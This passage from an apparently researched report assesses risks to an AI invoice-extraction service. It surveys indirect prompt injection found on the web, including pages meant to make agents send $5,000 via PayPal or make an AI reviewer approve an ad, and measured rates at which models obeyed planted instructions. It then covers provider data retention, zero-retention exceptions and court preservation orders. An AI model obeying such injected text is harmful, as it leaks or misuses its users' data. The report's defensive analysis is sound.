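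Two security companies have published examples from their own monitoring. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, published 12 cases in March. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten that Forcepoint found by searching for four common phrases. Neither company says how many pages it searched, so the lists show what people try but not how often. The lists also overlap, since both include a site designed to make an AI agent send $5,000 through PayPal.

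| Search | What it covered | Injections reported | Injections seeking data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Several snapshots of 2–3 billion pages | No total | "A small number" |
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion addresses, plus Censys and Shodan results | 15,387 | 13 |
| Unit 42 | Not stated | 12 cases | 1 |
| Sewani (Forcepoint) | Not stated | 10 cases | 1 |

All four counted jokes as well as attacks. One of Unit 42's cases is a blog post that tells AI systems to print the word "cabbage" five million times.

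### What the planted text was for

Khodayari and colleagues found 13 injections meant to extract data, less than 0.1% of all the injections they found. Nine targeted the system prompt and four targeted other secrets. The 13 injections appeared on ten pages, or at most one in every 120 million addresses searched.

The largest group, 8,894 injections, was meant to disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense. Another 4,093 were instructions not to reuse personal or copyrighted material, 3,096 were meant to expose bots, and 1,521 promoted something, such as a product or a job candidate. Some injections belonged to more than one group. In the Common Crawl data, 81% came from site operators, so much of this text was put there by website owners to resist automated copying.

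The few attempts at theft looked amateurish. Google's published example came from a website author running an experiment, and Google saw no significant use of the theft methods that security researchers published in 2025. Forcepoint's example asks for an API key, but it also tells the model not to reveal a "flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking contest, so it may be part of a puzzle. Sewani lists system prompt leakage among the aims of a second example, but says it actually asks for a generic refusal. Unit 42's only case is a copyright notice on a personal website that asks for a company's contact details.

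Unit 42 also sorted its wider findings by purpose. Nonsense output accounted for 28.6%, data destruction for 14.2%, and getting past content moderation for 9.5%. Unit 42 gave no separate figure for data theft, which must fall within the 24.8% labelled "others".

### Whether the numbers are rising

Google reported that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Without the underlying counts, this could mean a rise from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The snapshots Google compared also differ in size, and it doesn't say whether it corrected for that. Its malicious category includes attempts to delete files as well as attempts to steal data, so the 32% doesn't show how much theft attempts alone increased.

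Khodayari and colleagues checked older copies of the pages where they had found injections. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection at that time. This shows that planted text tends to stay in place, but it can't establish that injections became more common, because the sample excluded pages that had removed their injections before October 2025.

### How often models follow it

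Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections they had found by asking 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received each page in four formats, giving 5,200 runs. The models followed the injected instructions in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 4.2% for small open models, 1.2% for large ones, 0.6% for medium-sized ones, and 0.6% for closed commercial models. In six cases, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

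Models followed the text in 3.9% of runs when they received the page as plain text and in 1.1% when they received its HTML. The HTML shows that a passage is hidden from human readers, a clue that a service may discard if it converts an invoice to plain text before sending it to the model. The rate was lowest, at 0.2%, when models received the complete server response, but about a quarter of those runs failed, largely because the input was too long for some models.

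These models had no tools or secrets, and probably few if any of the 100 injections sought data. So the 1.6% is a fair estimate of how often models obey the mostly crude text now planted on the web, but weak evidence of how often a deliberate attempt at theft would succeed.

### What these searches miss

A search for known phrases finds the attacks that current models resist best. It could easily miss text like the EchoLeak email, which read like a request to a person, or the disguised pages that worked on GPT-4o, which presented the leak as part of the task. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed unfamiliar, disguised and non-English wording, and that a site could show its hostile text only to AI agents.

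More importantly for the invoice service, none of the searches covered private email or attachments. An attacker who wants one company's documents can email that company directly, so they have little reason to put instructions on a public page and hope the company's assistant visits it. The rate in business mail could therefore be far higher than the rate on the public web. It could also be lower, because website owners have reasons, not shared by suppliers, to resist AI systems.

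Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Sewani does see signs of organised tools, because the same wording appears on unrelated sites. Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition, as 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections they found. Website owners copying one another is a simpler explanation for much of this repetition, since the most common template is just a request for random numbers.

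### Signs of criminal use

Some of the planted text is plainly criminal. One page that Unit 42 found advertises military-style glasses at a fake discount and contains 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. But Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a real advertising system.

In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to use the technique against AI agents. This is evidence of intent, but a tool can be built and even sold without anything being stolen. The four web searches found no documented theft of private files or credentials by an injected document, and the vendors and researchers behind the attacks on Copilot reported no known victims.

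Confirmed attacks from 2026 used methods other than prompt injection. The attacker who poisoned LiteLLM got in with a key that someone had published by mistake. Claw Times, summarising an OWASP report on eight major incidents between January and early April, describes attackers who used Claude to automate reconnaissance and write exploits against Mexican government agencies. Those attackers were using Claude as their own tool, so they didn't need to inject prompts into anyone else's AI service.

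### OWASP's record of incidents

OWASP collected a broader set of data for its August 2026 list. According to the software security company ReversingLabs, OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Automated classifiers found that 6,639 of them, or 86%, contained enough detail to sort by type of risk. The final ranking gave the incidents a weight of one quarter and practitioners' votes three quarters. OWASP chose these weights so that a single noisy year of data couldn't override the experts, but the data could still move an entry where the two differed widely.

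The experts voted prompt injection first, but by incidents alone it would have fallen outside the top ten. The votes and the incidents agreed on sensitive information disclosure, which came second in the final list. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* explains that such disclosure typically begins when users enter confidential material by accident and the model later reveals it. Its high rank therefore doesn't mean that hostile documents often steal data.

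The corpus also uses "incident" for different things. A vulnerability database records flaws, so a flaw that nobody exploited and one that exposed a thousand companies can each have a single entry. Some flaws lack a useful entry even after they are fixed, as two of the three ReLeak flaws did.

Some incidents also fit more than one category. If a hostile email makes an assistant send out a contract, the cause is prompt injection and the result is disclosure. The incident might also count as excessive agency, OWASP's term for giving an AI system more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. That category rose from sixth place to third. If the classifiers favoured results over causes, their labelling would account for part of the gap between the votes and the data.

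### Three explanations for the low count

OWASP attributes the low count to good defences. In its words, "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." The security company Invicti accepts this and concludes that the low count is a sign of defences working. Two other explanations would produce the same record. Attackers may rarely try, because stolen passwords and ordinary software flaws are easier to use, or thefts may happen without anyone noticing. The number of recorded thefts is

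recorded thefts = attempts × share that succeed × share noticed and reported.

Each explanation makes a different factor small. With invented numbers, all three can lead to ten recorded thefts:

| Explanation | Attempts | Succeed | Actual thefts | Noticed and reported | Recorded thefts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defences | 100,000 | 0.02% | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Easier routes | 100 | 20% | 20 | 50% | 10 |
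| Unnoticed leaks | 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 | 0.5% | 10 |

The first two imply the same harm today but different risks in the future. If attackers currently find other methods easier, thefts could rise quickly once those methods become harder or injection becomes easier.

There is evidence of strong defences. The best models resist most injections in tests, and ChatGPT blocked pages that worked on the bare model. But many companies use models that are much easier to hijack, including open models that failed in well over half of Gray Swan's test scenarios. If attackers were trying hard everywhere, thefts from those companies should be showing up. Companies also work hard to prevent disclosure of sensitive information, yet it ranks high in the incident data, perhaps because it often happens by accident. OWASP's explanation is also hard to reconcile with the view of Steve Wilson, the list's founder,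 who told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are advancing faster than models learn to detect them.

The web searches support the explanation that attackers have easier routes, at least for public pages. They found almost no planted text that sought data, and a model's defences can't directly hide such text from a search, because it stays on the page whether or not any model obeys it. Google's explanation is that criminals weigh effort against benefit, and that injection used to be difficult while hijacked AI systems often couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions reliably. It expects attacks to grow in number and quality as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work.

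Unnoticed leaks are the hardest explanation to dismiss. ShadowLeak was invisible to the customer's security software, and the eBay team's agents usually gave harmless-looking answers while contacting the attacker's server. If a company later found that a rival had its documents, it would probably suspect an employee or a stolen password first. Nobody has published a search of email like those of the web, so all three explanations remain possible for email.

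### What data would settle it

The companies that run assistants could do most to answer the question by publishing how many documents their assistants read, how many contained hostile instructions, how often the model followed them, and how often data leaked. Many attempts with few successes would support OWASP, while few attempts would suggest that attackers have easier routes. OpenAI said that most known attacks on ChatGPT failed, but did not give these counts with that statement.

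Vendors can look for unnoticed leaks by rechecking old logs for an attack once they know how it works. Outsiders could plant fake secrets, such as API keys that raise an alarm when someone tries them, in two similar groups of mailboxes and connect an AI assistant to only one group. If thieves used the keys from the connected mailboxes more often, the assistant would be the likely route for the additional thefts. Investigators of ordinary breaches could also record whether the victim had an assistant with access to the stolen files, and check what it had read before the theft.

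The invoice company could inspect its own documents, but a small sample could not rule out rare attacks. If it checked 10,000 random invoices and found no hostile text, the upper end of the 95% interval for the attack rate would still be about 4 in 10,000. At 1,000 invoices a day, that rate would mean almost three hostile invoices a week.

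## What providers and others keep after the request

Each request gives a customer's document to another company, the model provider. The provider may store the document, let its staff review it, expose it in a breach or have to hand it over to a court. These risks come from sending the document, so they remain even if nobody attempts prompt injection or the model resists every attempt.

### How the copies build up

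Suppose the provider keeps each request for 30 days and the service makes 1,000 requests a day. The provider will then hold 30,000 requests at any time. Purpose-scoped requests would contain 30,000 invoices in total. Wide requests would also contain 600,000 copies of older documents, 20 per request, and a mailbox token in each request.

Many of the 600,000 are repeats, because a document stays among a user's latest 20 for many requests, so a thief would get fewer than 600,000 different documents. But the wide request sends emails the extraction didn't need, and anyone who opens a single stored request sees 21 documents instead of one.

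It also keeps each document at the provider longer, because every new request makes a fresh copy. If a user receives two documents a week, each one stays among the latest 20 for about ten weeks. The provider deletes the last copy 30 days after that, roughly 100 days after the document arrived. The purpose-scoped request makes one copy, which lasts 30 days.

### The terms for business customers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google store ordinary business requests for a limited time, mainly to detect abuse. OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* sets the same limit. Google's *Abuse monitoring* sets 55 days for the Gemini API, its service for developers.

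Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes conversations as not retained by default, except with certain advanced models, but also calls 30 days the standard setting. Developers should plan for 30 days of retention unless their contract sets a shorter period.

None of the three trains its models on paid requests by default. Google offers up to 50% off some models to developers who allow this training, and warns them not to submit sensitive data under that arrangement. If the invoice company accepted the discount, it would be letting Google train on other people's invoices. Google may also use data from its free service, but its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* require developers to use the paid service for any application offered to users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

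Google changed another default for projects created on or after October 26, 2026. According to Google's *Data logging and sharing*, these projects log standard text-generation calls for the developer's own use, separately from the abuse logs. The developer can turn these logs off or shorten the period they are kept from 55 days to as little as seven, but a developer who sets up a new project the same way as an old one may not notice the change.

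Some features store data separately because they could not work otherwise. Google's *Zero data retention in the Gemini Developer API* lists several, including uploaded files and saved conversations. The dates below, all in 2026, show when each term applied:

| Term | OpenAI API | Anthropic API | Google Gemini API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests and replies | Up to 30 days (November 6) | Up to 30 days (June 8) | 55 days (April 28) |
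| Use for training | Only if the customer opts in (November 6) | Only with express permission (November 10) | Only if the customer shares logs or takes the discount (November 1) |
| Flagged content | Longer than 30 days where reasonably necessary to prevent harm (November 6) | Up to 2 years, and classifier scores up to 7 years (June 8) | Staff may review it; no separate period given (April 28) |
| Uploaded files | Until deletion or a chosen expiry date (November 6) | Until deletion or a chosen expiry date (November 10) | Until deletion or expiry (May 28) |
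| Batches | Until deletion (November 6) | 29 days (November 10) | No separate period given (May 28) |
| Saved conversations | At least 30 days by default in the Responses API, until deletion in the Conversations API (November 6) | Agent sessions until deletion (November 10) | On by default in the Interactions API (May 28) |
| Caches | Up to 24 hours (November 6) | In memory until the cache expires (November 10) | In memory for up to 24 hours; caches the developer creates last as long as the developer chooses (May 28) |
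| Zero data retention | With approval, for an organisation or project (November 6) | On request, for an organisation (November 10) | With approval, for a project (May 28) |

How long a provider keeps an invoice can depend more on how the developer sends it than on the headline retention period. If the developer includes it in an ordinary request, OpenAI normally deletes it from its abuse logs within 30 days. If the developer uploads the same invoice as a file and sets no expiry date, OpenAI keeps it until someone deletes it. Support requests can also prolong storage. If the developer's company includes a failed invoice in a bug report to Anthropic, Anthropic keeps the report for five years.

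Developers also need to be careful about what they put in the fixed form for the reply. Anthropic caches the form for up to 24 hours after its last use and does not protect it as it does messages containing health data. OpenAI's promises about the region where it stores data do not cover the form. A form that asks for a vendor, date and amount reveals nothing, but if the developer lists a user's suppliers as the allowed values for the vendor field, the form contains the suppliers' names.

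A hostile invoice could cause a provider to store a request for longer, even if the model ignored the invoice's instructions. Its text might trigger one of the provider's abuse classifiers, and Anthropic could then keep the whole request for up to two years. With the wide request, that would include the 20 harmless documents sent with the invoice.

Customers can't inspect a provider's storage to check that it keeps to these terms. Independent auditors can examine whether a provider follows its own rules, but they usually test samples, and an audit may not cover every service or feature. Court cases sometimes reveal what a provider actually keeps.

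### Where zero data retention stops

Under zero data retention, the provider agrees not to keep requests and replies after answering. This removes most of the 30,000 stored invoices, but each provider makes exceptions.

Many exceptions to zero data retention involve features that store data. Anthropic doesn't stop customers who have this arrangement from using them. If the invoice company sends a batch of requests, Anthropic keeps it for 29 days, and the company may not realise that the arrangement doesn't cover it. Customers who have enabled Anthropic's controls for health data get an error message when they try to use most such features. OpenAI overrides a request to save a reply if the customer has zero data retention, but it still stores uploaded files and batches.

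Google's Interactions API saves conversations unless the developer turns this off. If the model uses Google Search to check a vendor's details, Google stores the prompt, its context and the answer for 30 days, and the developer can't prevent this.

"Zero data retention" also allows short-lived caches. Google doesn't count a cache held only in memory for up to 24 hours as retention, and OpenAI may keep encrypted cache data for up to 24 hours on the machines that run its models. On Google's cloud service for businesses, supported models can also write cached data to durable storage for up to 24 hours unless the customer turns this off, according to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

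Flagged material is another exception. Anthropic may keep flagged requests for up to two years even under zero data retention, and it always keeps the results of its safety classifiers. OpenAI scans images and files for child sexual abuse material and keeps any image its classifier flags so that staff can review it. Scanned invoices go through the same check, though false alarms on them should be rare.

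Since June 9, 2026, retention has also depended on the model. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* introduced 30 days of storage for its most capable models, even for customers with zero data retention. The policy now covers the Claude Fable and Mythos models from version 5 to 5.2, unless Anthropic expressly authorises an exception. Anthropic's reason is that some misuse is visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. Staff cannot read the stored conversations by default, and Anthropic records every access by its few approved reviewers in a log they cannot alter.

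The invoice company can avoid this rule without using a model that is easier to hijack. Claude Opus 5 is not on the list, and it resisted slightly more attacks than Claude Fable 5 in Gray Swan's July comparison.

OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from specific customers for specific models after written notice. Depending on the arrangement, it may then keep their content in encrypted logs that staff can't normally read, or keep flagged content that staff may review. It also offers zero data retention with automated safety monitoring, but customers must provide storage that they control. Developers therefore have to recheck the terms whenever their service adopts a new model or feature.

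### A court order to keep deleted chats

A lawsuit can override a provider's normal deletion schedule. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other news organisations and authors brought similar cases. The news organisations wanted OpenAI to stop deleting ChatGPT's output logs, which might show the chatbot reproducing their articles.

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused a general preservation request in January 2025, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that users' wishes and many privacy laws required deletion. After the news organisations asked again, Wang's May 13 order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) required OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

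The order affected users of ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers without zero data retention, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention. OpenAI said it never stored that last group's requests or replies, so it had nothing to preserve. Zero data retention therefore protected customers from a legal demand as well as from a possible breach. Data a provider stores under one of the exceptions would not have this protection.

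OpenAI asked the district judge, Sidney Stein, to reconsider. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Stein refused on June 26, reasoning that some users might delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on September 26, 2025. By then, OpenAI would have been storing about 166,000 requests, instead of 30,000, from an invoice company that made 1,000 API requests a day without zero data retention. The total includes requests from the 136 days since the order and from the 30 days before it, which OpenAI had not yet deleted when the order began.

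The two sides had agreed to end OpenAI's duty to preserve data, and the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) recorded the terms on October 9. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep saving new data from accounts linked to websites that the news organisations had named. OpenAI wrote that only a small legal and security team could open the older data, and that it would not give that data to the Times or the court "at this time".

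The plaintiffs did obtain other chats. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, reports that they first asked for 120 million ChatGPT logs, then accepted OpenAI's offer of a sample of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample and hand over only the chats that involved the plaintiffs' works. Wang rejected this, and Stein upheld the decision on January 5, 2026. Stein accepted that users had a sincere interest in privacy, but considered the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and an existing confidentiality order enough to protect it.

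OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* confirms that the company complied. It also notes that Wang had relied partly on Anthropic's willingness to produce five million conversations in another case. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang ordered OpenAI in March to produce another 88 million logs.

Part of Stein's reasoning fits the invoice service badly. Stein distinguished ChatGPT users from wiretapped people because the users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI. A vendor who emails an invoice hasn't chosen to submit it to an AI provider and may not know that one will receive it. Identifying details are also harder to remove from an invoice than from most chats, because the names, prices and bank details are the content.

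The case is also some evidence that OpenAI deleted data as it had promised its customers, since Wang's order treats the deletion of logs as an established fact. The plaintiffs consider some of the deletion improper. Moreno (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* that in July 2026 they asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting chat logs and concealing that it could search them. Crane-Newman, whose newspaper is one of the plaintiffs, reports in *Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI* that OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false". In August, OpenAI told the court that it had not violated a preservation order, as Moreno (2026) reports in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*.

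### A breach at a supplier's supplier

A provider has its own suppliers, and the invoice company has no contract with them. OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to study how developers used its API website. In November 2025, an attacker got into part of Mixpanel's systems and copied data about those developers.

OpenAI's November 26 notice about the Mixpanel analytics breach mentioned earlier listed contact and browser details, approximate locations and account numbers. The stolen data contained no chats, API requests, passwords, API keys or payment details. It also contained no invoices, because Mixpanel never had them. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel.

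The stolen data described the account holders, so zero data retention, which covers requests and replies, would not have helped. OpenAI had limited the damage by not giving Mixpanel the contents of requests. Similarly, the invoice company limits the damage from a breach at OpenAI when it sends one document instead of 21.

Some suppliers handle the actual requests. OpenAI uses Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, to decrypt requests sent to its regional addresses in the United States and Europe. If the model calls an outside tool, the company that runs it receives data under its own retention policy. The developer can avoid sending data to tool companies by attaching no tools, but can't control how OpenAI receives its requests.

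### Keeping documents away from the provider

The invoice company could go further than changing its contract and change where the model runs. Each option moves the trust to somebody else:

| Remedy | What it removes | Whom the company must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | The provider's stored copy, apart from the exceptions | The provider, to apply the setting correctly |
| A commercial model through a cloud company | In some arrangements, the model maker's copy | The cloud company, and sometimes the model maker too |
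| A downloadable model on rented machines | Any copy held by a model provider | The cloud company |
| A downloadable model on the company's own machines | Any copy of the request outside the company | Its own staff, and the suppliers of the model and software |
| Confidential computing | The machine operator's ability to read the invoice during processing | The chip maker, and whoever wrote the software that handles the invoice |

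Many businesses already keep their data with Amazon, Google or Microsoft and can call commercial models there. Customers may not be able to tell from a product's name who handles their data. Amazon processes requests to Claude on Amazon Bedrock, but Anthropic processes those made through Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic is also the processor for Claude in Microsoft Foundry. Google Cloud offers one version of Claude managed by Google and another managed by Anthropic.

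A model's retention rules can still apply when a customer uses it through a cloud provider. Google logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days when its cloud customers use Claude Fable, Claude Mythos or the GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models. A customer can avoid this only if the model's maker approves zero data retention. According to Anthropic, data retained for its covered models on Google's platform stays in Google's cloud. But Google requires customers who use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to agree to share the data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, so the invoice company would have to trust both companies if it used either model.

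For most of its own models, Google logs only prompts that its classifiers flag. It may keep them for up to 90 days, and staff may read them. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from this logging by default, so a small company on the standard online terms gets less privacy than a large one.

If the company runs a downloadable model on its own machines, no outside provider receives the invoice, so none can store it or hand it over. A court could still order the company to produce its records. The company also has to protect the machines and decide what to log.

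The loss of ability is now modest. Sebastian Raschka, a machine learning researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on December 3 the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models, and the best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Extracting three fields from an invoice probably doesn't need the newest model.

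In Gray Swan's tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro was far worse at resisting prompt injection than the best closed models. That weakness is acceptable in an extraction call, but not in a general assistant with access to the mailbox.

With confidential computing, the invoice goes to a cloud company's machine, but the processor encrypts the part of memory where the model runs. Before sending anything, the invoice service requests an attestation, a signed statement identifying the machine's hardware and software. The service checks the signature against the chip maker's key and compares the software's fingerprint with the expected one. It then encrypts the invoice so that only the protected software can open it. If everything works as designed, the cloud company's administrators cannot read the invoice while the model is processing it.

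Attestation proves which software is running, but not that the software is harmless. A program that writes every invoice to an ordinary log would pass the check if the customer had approved its fingerprint, so someone independent needs to inspect the code. The hardware can also be attacked. In 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, which extracted keys from such systems through a device attached to the server's memory. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a dishonest data centre employee might have.
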